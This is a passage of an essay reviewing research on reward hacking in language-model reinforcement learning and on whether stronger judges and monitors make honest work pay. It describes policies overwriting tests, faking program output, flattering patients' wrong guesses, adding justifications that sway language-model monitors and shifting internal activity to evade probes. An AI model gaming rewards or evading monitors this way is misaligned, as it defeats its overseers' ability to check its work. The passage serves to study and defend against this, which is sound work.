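# Whether a Strong Enough Judge Makes Competent Work the Easiest Way to Earn Reward

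## How a judge trains a policy, and the two claims about where this leads

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving each thing it tries a numerical score and making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AI developers apply the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to write by predicting text. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the method central to building language models that reason well.

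A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, produces the reward. The model in training is called the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into outputs. Because judges make mistakes, a policy can raise its reward either by getting better at the task or by getting better at producing what the judge mistakes for success. Researchers disagree about whether a good enough judge makes improving at the task the easier way.

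### One step of training

Given a programming problem as a prompt, the policy writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The judge scores every answer. A training algorithm then changes the policy's internal numbers a little, so that higher-scoring answers become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. After a few hundred such steps, on thousands of prompts, the policy can write quite differently.

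The recent experiments on judges mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. It makes outputs above the average more likely and outputs below it less likely, and scales these changes according to how widely the group's scores vary. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while newer experiments often use 8 or 16. Suppose the policy writes eight programs, of which two pass and earn 1 while six fail and earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing program, at 0.75 above it, is pushed up more strongly than each failing program, at 0.25 below it, is pushed down. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so even a flawless judge cannot teach the policy a task it never gets right.

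The algorithm uses only the scores, so if one of the two passing programs is sound and the other passed by using a trick, it reinforces both equally. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes. But training can only reinforce what the policy writes, so a trick that never appears among the samples is never rewarded, even if the judge would accept it.

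### What can serve as a judge

An exact checker is an ordinary program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with a stored one, runs code against a suite of tests, or verifies a formal proof. These checkers can still make mistakes. One that matches text may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work. Test suites tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. In one audit from Gupta and Joshi's survey, an attacker with repeated attempts found a wrong patch that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs.

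Much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. One substitute is a learned reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Developers train it on many pairs of outputs in which a person marked the better one. Another substitute is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that developers prompt to grade the output, sometimes after fine-tuning it for the job. These judges are flexible, but some will approve a response that consists of a single colon.

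For each prompt, a rubric judge receives a list of weighted criteria, marks each one as met or not met, and gives a reward equal to the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for a medical question might give five points for naming a dangerous drug interaction and two for advising a visit to a doctor, so an answer that does only the first earns 5/7 of the reward. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), rubrics are attractive because they replace a model's vague impression of overall quality with readable sub-goals.

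*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that human labels are expensive. It says the cheaper sources have drawbacks too, since labels from AI models carry those models' biases and rule-based checks suit only particular kinds of task.

### Competent work, exploits and reward hacking

A prompt might ask for a function that tells whether a whole number is prime, with a test suite as the judge that tries the function on 7, 12 and 31. A function that searches for divisors would pass. A function that only stores the answers for those three numbers would also pass and earn the same reward, even though it is useless for any other number.

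The function that searches for divisors is competent work, meaning output that does the task as a fully informed user would want. The table of stored answers is an exploit, meaning output that the judge rewards even though the policy has not done the task. Reward hacking means raising the judge's score through exploits instead of competent work.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a real version of this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode and rewarded it with 3 points for passing the tests, plus half a point for code that compiles. An answer could bypass the evaluation by including its own definition of the function that runs the tests. Nobody told the policy about this exploit or primed it with examples, but it found the exploit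 during training.

These definitions don't depend on motives. A sloppy program that happens to pass a thin test suite is an exploit even if the policy has nothing like an intention to cheat, and a policy that writes sound code only because it earns reward is doing competent work. The question here is what the policy does, and finding out why it does it takes a different kind of experiment. Researchers at OpenAI, for instance, train a model on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers a different one. The model then has to choose between the two styles.

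### Checking the judge with a hidden reference

The training score cannot reveal reward hacking, because exploits raise it just as competent work does. The usual remedy is to have a second, stronger judge score the policy's outputs, without using those scores in training. If the training score rises and this reference judge's score does not, the policy is probably learning exploits.

The method goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before real quality suffered. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of humans. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of outputs and used those labels to train smaller reward models,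 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the policies' quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that making the gold model much larger than the others imitates a real difficulty, which is that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

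The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, then turned and fell. For reinforcement learning the researchers fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions; the fit probably fails very close to the start.) They could hold α constant across all sizes of reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Setting the slope of the curve to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). A smaller β therefore means a later peak and, as long as α is larger than β, a higher one. Bigger reward models let the policy travel further before more training did harm.

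Gao and colleagues also found that training the reward model on more comparisons helped, once there were more than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. This is some evidence that a more capable policy doesn't automatically do more damage, but it is weak because they tried only two policy sizes. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

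Later work used the same method and found the same pattern. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When policies were trained with smaller judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training score rose while the gold score began to drop. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training from human feedback, describes this as a recurring pattern in such runs, in which the training reward looks healthy throughout while outside evaluations peak and then decline.

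A reference judge can still be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues, who use a panel of three frontier models, call it "a stronger reference, not ground truth". The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for shared error. Humans can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to merely look as if it were grasping a ball. Answers in mathematics are easier to check. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, hid a rule-based answer checker from the policy, and the checker matched a blind manual audit on 195 of 200 responses.

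A wide gap between the two scores is good evidence of reward hacking, but the lack of a gap doesn't rule it out, because the policy may have fooled both judges, as some of Liu and colleagues' policies did.

### The two claims

The optimistic claim is that once a judge is good enough, competent work becomes the easiest way to score well, and training moves towards it for that reason alone. The strongest version of the claim allows for an imperfect judge, as long as the judge rejects the tricks a policy is likely to stumble on and the remaining tricks are rare, unreliable or as laborious as the task itself. Training strengthens the behaviour it samples and rewards, so if honest attempts earn more reward than tricks, they become more common. The policy then solves more tasks, which widens the gap in reward between honest attempts and tricks.

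A proposal from OpenAI relies on a narrow version of the claim. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose having the model follow its answer with a "confession" of anything it did wrong, and rewarding the confession only for honesty. They argue that a policy is less likely to hack this reward than the ordinary reward for the task. The proposal works only if admitting faults is an easier way to earn the confession reward than hiding them. The general claim is much stronger because it covers every kind of work.

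According to the counterclaim, every finite judge leaves gaps, and training is a search that will find them. A theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) supports this. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they call a judge's reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer those two rooms cleaned. They prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, every imperfect reward is hackable unless either it or the true reward scores all policies the same.

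The counterclaim is most worrying when the policy improves faster than the judge. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a forum post, describes a model that can use "smaller and smaller holes in the grader" as it grows more capable during training. On this view, a better judge removes the crude exploits and leaves the subtle ones, which people are least likely to notice.

Both claims can be true, because a gap can exist even if exploiting it is a worse way to earn reward than honest work. The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists among all possible policies, but not that training reaches it. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, the policy could overwrite the tests throughout. But with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random, this exploit would have earned about 0.8 points on average, against roughly 1.25 for an honest attempt. Lyu and colleagues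 planted 14 known tricks in the starting policies of 33 of their 36 main runs, and a trick took hold in only 12.

A flawed judge can also make cheating easier than doing the task. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the researchers deliberately built flaws into the checker. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that gave reward only half the time.

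The claims contradict each other if one side says that a strong enough judge always keeps competent work the easiest way to earn reward, for any policy and any length of training, and the other says that enough training defeats every judge. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted partly supports both. A larger reward model moves the peak further out, so a run of ordinary length may end before reaching it. But as long as β is above zero there is a peak, and training beyond it makes the outputs worse. Those experiments used a fixed reward model and fairly weak policies. A stronger policy solves more tasks honestly and may also find exploits that a weaker one would never have sampled, so both competent work and exploiting the judge can become easier.

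## What it means for competent work to be the easiest route

When researchers call honest work or cheating "easier", they can mean at least three things: that it earns more reward on average, that it takes less effort, or that the policy finds it sooner. A better judge changes how much reward each kind of output earns, but it doesn't directly affect how much effort the output takes or what the policy tries.

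### Reward, effort and discovery

The behaviour that earns the most is the one with the highest expected reward, averaged over successes and failures. Which behaviour that is depends on the policy's ability, because a task with a high reward for success has a low expected reward for a policy that usually fails at it.

A medical-advice environment from Wong and colleagues shows why a policy's ability matters. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own guess earns half a point. The patient guesses wrongly in half of the prompts. The policy learned to agree with patients, which Wong and colleagues call a suboptimal strategy because correct answers earn twice as much. That is true for a policy that knows the right answers, but this one matched the physician only about 25% of the time before training, so at that point it would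 have earned more by agreeing with the patient. Ignoring the guesses would have earned it roughly 0.25 points per question. Always agreeing would have earned 1 point when the patient was right and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.75 on average. These calculated averages assume that the judge always recognises agreement and that an honest mistake rarely matches the patient's guess.

Effort is harder to measure. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that reward hacking happens when the exploit is easier than the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at successive points, force it to answer at each one, and record the reward it would get. In one experiment they put the correct answer to each maths problem into the prompt, disguised as a problem number. A policy that had learned to copy the number could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning,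 while an honestly trained policy needed nearly all of it. The length of the reasoning didn't distinguish the two policies, because the cheating one kept writing plausible mathematics.

Wang and colleagues' measure identified cheating answers in mathematics almost perfectly, so exploits and low effort clearly went together there. But the researchers had planted the loopholes themselves and made them easy to use, which leaves open whether exploits usually take little effort. A policy that had mastered a problem might also reach the answer early.

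This kind of training usually doesn't reward saving effort. The coding environment of Wong and colleagues has no penalty for length, so a careful forty-line program and a one-line trick get the same reward if both pass. Effort matters indirectly, because a laborious task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, which lowers the solve rate (the share of honest attempts that succeed).

What the policy finds first depends on what it already does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a form of natural selection, in which a behaviour spreads if it earns more than the average. If p is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, their simplest equation is

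dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how widely the rewards vary. J is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common, and the starting share has a large effect on how quickly. Even with a flawless judge, the equation makes progress about 127 times slower on a problem that the policy gets right 1% of the time than on one it gets right half the time. If several correct methods earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others.

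Exploits also depend on the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues could predict which exploit a policy would learn first from how often the policy produced each one and how often the judge accepted it.

A route can be easiest in one of the three senses but not in another. On about 90% of problems, one of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted a bare assertion that the answer was correct, while the policy could solve the hard problems only about 17% of the time. The assertion therefore earned reward far more often than solving the problem did, and took much less work. But the policy hardly ever used tricks like this. Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled before training used any of the 14 known tricks, and in three runs without planted tricks, none of them took hold over 300 steps of training.

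The approach that takes less work can also earn less reward. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, overwriting the tests takes only a line or two of code, far less work than solving a hard programming problem. But with the 90% monitor mentioned earlier, the honest attempt earns more reward.

### A break-even condition

The optimistic claim is mainly about reward, and the coding environment is simple enough to work out how strong a monitor has to be. The rewards are still 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling, and a program that the monitor flags as an exploit loses 3 points. Wong and colleagues don't give a general break-even condition, but it can be calculated from these rewards.

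Let d be the detection rate, the share of exploits that the monitor flags. Let s be the solve rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. Suppose that every exploit compiles and passes, and that every honest attempt at least compiles. The average rewards are then

exploit: 3.5 − 3d

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

and honest work pays better when

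d > 1 − s + f.

With d = 0.9, s = 0.35 and f = 0.1, the exploit earns 0.8 and the honest attempt earns 1.25, matching the figures from Wong and colleagues given earlier. They describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but if only correct attempts could trigger one, the honest average would be about 1.45. The average is 1.25 only if false alarms also hit failed attempts at the same rate.

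The result is sensitive to the solve rate. At s = 0.20, with the same monitor, both behaviours earn 0.8. The policy's solve rate on the standard set of problems is 0.20 before training, so training with a 90% monitor begins with a tie. At s = 0.05, the detection rate would have to exceed 1.05 for honest attempts to earn more, which is impossible. Even if the monitor caught every exploit, each would still earn the 0.5 points for compiling, while honest attempts would average only 0.35.

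Better detection can't help once false alarms are as frequent as correct solutions, because honest attempts then lose at least as much reward to the monitor as they gain by solving problems. A trivial program that compiles, attempts nothing and isn't flagged by the monitor would do at least as well as an honest attempt. A few of Wong and colleagues' runs collapsed in this way, with answers such as a function that returned its input.

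If the monitor is equally accurate on exploits and honest attempts, with accuracy a, then d = a and f = 1 − a, and the condition becomes

a > 1 − s/2.

Whether a judge is strong enough depends on how hard the task is for the policy in training. Wong and colleagues used three training sets on which the policy began with solve rates of 20%, 38% and 49%. The monitor needs to be right 90% of the time on the hardest set, 81% on the middle one and 75.5% on the easiest. A monitor that is right 85% of the time is therefore strong enough for the two easier sets but too weak for the hardest. At a solve rate of 5%, it would have to be right more than 97.5% of the time.

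Real monitors are rarely equally accurate on both kinds of output. The table uses the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training, and the last column is calculated from them. Some of the monitors are language models that read the program. The others are versions of a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, with different thresholds for flagging outputs.

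| Monitor | Exploits caught | False alarms | Honest work pays above a solve rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 4.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2% | 11.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.3% | 3.5% | 36.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0% | 4.2% | 37.2% |
| Probe, flags readily | 88% | 39.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe, standard setting | 51% | 9.6% | 58.6% |
| Probe, flags rarely | 13% | 0.8% | 87.8% |

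False alarms offset most of the benefit of making the probe more sensitive. Moving from the standard setting to the more sensitive one raises detection by 37 percentage points, but it also raises false alarms by 30, so the solve rate needed for competent work to be the easiest route falls by only about 7 points. Kimi K2.5 catches about as many exploits as the probe at the more sensitive setting, but the solve rate needed is only a third as high because Kimi seldom flags honest work.

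The size of the penalty matters as well. If the monitor deducts P points instead of 3, honest work pays when

d − f > (3/P)(1 − s).

Doubling the penalty to 6 halves the gap the monitor needs between its detection and false-alarm rates. The 90% monitor would then be good enough even at a solve rate of 5%, so the impossibility at that solve rate comes partly from the choice of penalty. If the penalty is halved to 1.5, no monitor can make honest work the easiest route when the policy solves fewer than half the problems, and Wong and colleagues found that penalties this light did nothing to stop the hacking. Setting the penalty very high also carries a risk, because they found that a monitor which dominates the reward gives the policy more incentive to learn to evade it.

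### When the rates change

Honest attempts can earn more than the exploit on average but less on hard problems. Suppose that half the problems have a solve rate of 60% and the other half 10%, for an average of 35%. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts earn 1.25 on average, compared with 0.8 for the exploit, but only 0.5 on the harder half. GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so it would favour the exploit on those harder problems, and a policy that learned it there might also use it on easy ones. Hard prompts also have a disproportionate influence on training. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, an accepted exploit was reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard prompt as on an easy one.

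Ordinary test suites produce a version of this problem without any deliberate trick. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only wrong code in those groups. But rewarded wrong code did not become more common during training, and the starting policy already made most of the same mistakes about as often. Rewarding wrong code in some groups therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make it spread, though the sample was small and the study could have missed a modest increase.

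The break-even condition also treats the three rates as fixed, while training changes all of them. In points of reward, the advantage of an honest attempt over an exploit is

3(s + d − f − 1).

A ten-percentage-point rise in the solve rate therefore exactly offsets a ten-percentage-point fall in detection. The policy that starts at a tie has s = 0.20, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If practice raises its solve rate to 0.35, honest work earns 0.45 more than the exploit, and detection could fall to 75% before the two earned the same. If detection falls to 70% over the same period, the exploit earns more than honest work (1.4 against 1.25), even though the policy has become more competent.

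Whichever behaviour earns more reward tends to reinforce itself. If honest attempts earn more, they become more common, which gives the policy more correct solutions to learn from and raises s. If exploits earn more, the policy gets less practice at the task and more at getting past the monitor. Small differences early in training could therefore determine which behaviour a run ends up with.

In practice, detection does get worse during training. Over three runs in which Wong and colleagues used Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy dropped by 43%. GLM 5.1 does slightly worse than Qwen3 235B in the table, but it lost less accuracy during training and left the policy better at the task. Ranking monitors by their error rates before training can therefore put them in the wrong order.

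The false-alarm rate can also change, sometimes along with the detection rate. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a probe initially flagged about 60% of outputs, although none was an exploit. The policy's internal activity then shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, so honest work earned more reward. The run looked clean, but when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a separate set of exploits, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, making it much less useful against any later exploit.

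Developers can try to keep detection high by updating the monitor as the policy changes. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), researchers training coding agents regularly sampled the current policy's work and revised the list of cheating patterns their monitor looked for. Across three benchmarks, agents trained with the monitor passed 0.56% of tasks by cheating and solved 60.53% honestly. Without it, they passed 28.57% by cheating and solved 40.22% honestly. That is a large improvement, but the study counts an attempt as cheating when it triggers the monitor, so exploits the monitor missed could be counted as honest solutions.

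Rad and colleagues require much less of the judge. In their model, correct answers win in the end whenever J is above zero, so a judge only slightly better than chance is enough. They tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative. Their result is compatible with the break-even condition, which reduces to d > f when s = 1, the same requirement as J > 0.

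Rad and colleagues let training strengthen correct answers separately from failed attempts, so the solve rate can keep rising, whereas the break-even condition gives each honest attempt a fixed chance of success. Real training is probably somewhere between the two, because overwriting the tests works on every problem, while the policy has to learn correct solutions more or less one kind of problem at a time.

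A policy may not learn to cheat even when cheating earns more reward. Without a monitor, d and f are both zero, and the exploit's 3.5 points exceed the average reward for an honest attempt unless the policy solves every problem. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on the hardest training set ended in reward hacking. On the easiest set only 60% did, and training for twice as long made almost no difference. In the remaining runs, the exploit earned more reward for less work throughout training, but the policy kept solving the problems. This was probably because honest attempts already succeeded often enough to receive most of the reinforcement, so the few exploits the policy tried gained little by comparison.

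## What makes a judge strong: accuracy, resistance to training, and coverage

The break-even condition takes a judge's error rates as given, and researchers usually measure those rates on outputs collected before training. Such a test can't show whether the rates will hold once a policy adapts to the judge, or whether the judge checks the right things.

"Strong" therefore refers to at least three different properties. Static accuracy is how often the judge is right on a fixed set of outputs from before training. Robustness is how much of that accuracy the judge keeps while a policy trains against it. Coverage is the share of what matters in a task that the judge is both instructed and able to check.

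### One property without the others

A judge can score well on a static test and still be exploited in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy model on mathematics problems. Their judge applied a rule-based answer checker, then passed whatever the checker rejected to a small language model. This raised the policy's average score on six benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with the rules alone. Fine-tuning the small model raised the share of correct answers it recognised, among those the rules had rejected, from 49% to 62%, and made its acceptances more reliable. But in training the policy found outputs that the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted, and its best benchmark score was only 55.6%. The judge also had little coverage, because it compared only final answers and would have rewarded a right answer reached through faulty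 reasoning.

The rule-based checker is much harder to exploit but much less accurate. On mathematics, more than 99% of the answers it accepts are correct, but on a set of general science questions it recognised only 47% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues also found that it misses more correct answers from more capable models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers. These misses reduce the reward for honest work, but they don't give the policy an exploit to learn.

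Process reward models grade every step of a solution, so they cover reasoning that an answer checker ignores, but they can be unreliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained against such a model, which suggests that much of the gain came from wording. In another, training against a process reward model cut a policy's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 71% to 31%.

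Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, is about as accurate and as hard to fool as a judge can be, but it checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and Lean doesn't check the translation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found vacuous statements, among other faults. Even if Lean checks every proof correctly, a policy could earn the reward by proving a vacuous statement without solving the intended problem.

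### Why a pattern does more harm than a coin flip

Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average, no matter how the policy writes it.

Now suppose the judge accepts wrong answers whenever they contain a certain phrase, and 20% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. A static test gives the same false-positive rate as before. But a wrong answer with the phrase now earns as much reward as a correct one, so training can spread the phrase until the judge accepts every answer. All the outputs in a group then get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

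For chance errors, the average reward of an output is

ρ + Jc,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ρ is the false-positive rate, and J is again the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. In the first example this is 0.2 + 0.8c. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels the 0.2, so the errors weaken the learning signal without changing its direction. No such formula holds for the second judge, because the reward for a wrong answer depends on how the policy writes it.

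The arithmetic experiments with the word "python", described earlier, come from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained two open models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker to which they added one kind of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of attempts at new problems that succeeded after training.

| Error built into the judge | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
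|---|---|---|
| (Before any training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

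When the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the two models lost about 3 and 6 percentage points. They lost far more when the wrong answers it accepted followed a pattern. Egashira and colleagues found that even a judge that started with a very low false-positive rate could cause a complete collapse.

The damage depended on what other behavior came with the rewarded pattern. Models rewarded for "Certainly" learned to open with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output.

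A smaller error rate could lead to a worse result. In one variation, the judge accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, so it made strictly fewer mistakes than a judge that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided judge systematically pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

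Rejections that follow a pattern are less harmful because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the judge rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Its answers met the judge's standard but would not suit a user who wanted English.

When Egashira and colleagues substituted an exact checker at every tenth step, policies that would otherwise have stalled kept improving. Preventing the collapse took an exact checker at every second step. These experiments used planted flaws in a simple task, so they show what patterned errors can do but not how common they are in practice. The same range of outcomes did appear in a 32-billion-parameter model.

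Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 76% to 72%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with just 30% reversed. Many training setups also penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that in their model this penalty makes training settle on a mixture of right and wrong answers, so extra training steps may not make up for a noisy judge.

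### What a static test can predict

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the better output a higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a benchmark with a similar measure, calls good accuracy necessary but not sufficient for strong training.

*R-Align* (2026) reports on two judges, Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, that did about equally well on three benchmarks. Each then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the training reward rose steadily under both. The policy's results on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

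One problem with ranking accuracy is that it treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes make no difference to training and a few help it. A version of the measure that accounts for harm usually predicted training results better, though its correlation with them was sometimes still weak.

In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges with a static accuracy of 81% or lower made the policy worse, while those with 92% or higher improved it. A static test may therefore be enough to rule out a poor judge, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two judges with similar scores.

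### Monitors that looked alike before training

Wong and colleagues compared static accuracy with robustness more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning switched off, in three environments: the coding problems, the medical chat in which agreeing with a patient's wrong guess earns half a point, and writing one-paragraph biographies. They ran each setup with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. Coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps, and biography runs lasted 200. In the coding environment, they counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if correct answers became less than half as common as before training.

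Some monitors were language models with a prompt that described reward hacking in general but didn't mention the loophole. Others were probes trained on unrelated examples, such as deceptive answers. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. Because these mistakes were random, they had no pattern for the policy to learn.

Before training, Qwen3 235B was about 86% accurate on the coding task and the standard probe was about 76% accurate. Most runs still ended in hacking when either was the monitor. The simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did as well or better, both at suppressing exploits and at preserving the policy's ability to program. A 70% monitor is too weak for these problems according to the break-even condition, so real monitors with higher static accuracy should have clearly outperformed it.

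The language-model monitor and the probe both failed because the policy adapted to them. Against the monitor, the policy more often surrounded its exploits with explanations that made them look legitimate. Against the probe, it first favoured exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Once hacking was common, the policy's internal activity shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. The policy learned to evade the probe from the penalty alone, without access to the probe's workings.

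Building a probe from known exploits helped only to a limited extent. Wong and colleagues built one from exploits that had appeared in three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe, hacking did not emerge and the policy's internal activity did not shift to avoid the probe. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activity shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. Changing the order of the training problems apparently made the probe easier to evade.

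GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same static accuracy, 85% to 86%, but GLM 5.1 held up better in training. The policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, only slightly more than the untrained model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, but Wong and colleagues compared only four judges, too few to establish a rule.

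Letting the judge reason before it gave a score made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning on, GLM 5.1 seemed more easily swayed by comments in which the policy justified its exploit.

Switching to a different judge after training doesn't necessarily expose the exploits. In the three runs where Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%, Wong and colleagues also gave the outputs to three judges not used in training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The estimates are imprecise (the range for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%), but all three drops are substantial.

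A hidden reference judge may therefore miss the same exploits if it is also a language model. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges together provide only about two independent votes.

### How the monitor enters the reward

The same monitor can work well or badly depending on what happens when it flags an output. Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence as the average size of its penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Runs in which the monitor had more influence were less likely to end in hacking (correlation −0.65). These runs also showed somewhat more of the shift in internal activity that defeats probes, though the size of that correlation was only about 0.24. When the penalty had twice its usual weight and grew in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers.

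Developers can screen flagged outputs, leaving them out of the training update instead of penalising them. Screening removed the policy's incentive to shift its internal activity, and no such shift occurred with probes. The policy could still learn exploits that the probe failed to flag, and screening brought no benefit with language-model judges.

Screening also failed in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues gave it perfect labels. Those labels marked an output as an exploit only if it successfully overwrote the tests and did not contain a correct solution. Training could therefore still reward correct programs that also overwrote the tests, and overwriting spread. The monitor made no mistakes and the policy could not fool it, but the definition of an exploit was too narrow, which is a failure of coverage. Because screening carries no penalty, nothing taught the policy to avoid overwriting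 the tests.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor. When hacking occurred on the easy set, it began about 70 steps later on average. Policies trained on easy problems also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the common test set, even among runs that hacked.

### Two cases where redesign worked

Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive and replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge for the language-model monitors and used screening for the probes.

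In the medical chat, both redesigned monitors reduced agreement with wrong guesses to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In the static test, the redesigned probe caught 75% of exploits, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of honest answers, up from 10%. Its static accuracy was 61%, a point lower than before, so a developer choosing between the two settings on accuracy would have picked the earlier one, which didn't work.

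The biography task shows how a reward can go wrong even when its fact-checking is fairly accurate. One language model extracts the factual claims from each biography, and another checks them against the person's Wikipedia entry. In a small validation study, people agreed with the second model's verdicts 88.5% of the time. The reward sums three scores: the share of claims that the entry supports, the number of claims up to a maximum of 15, and the quality of the writing. The loophole was that the number of claims counted double.

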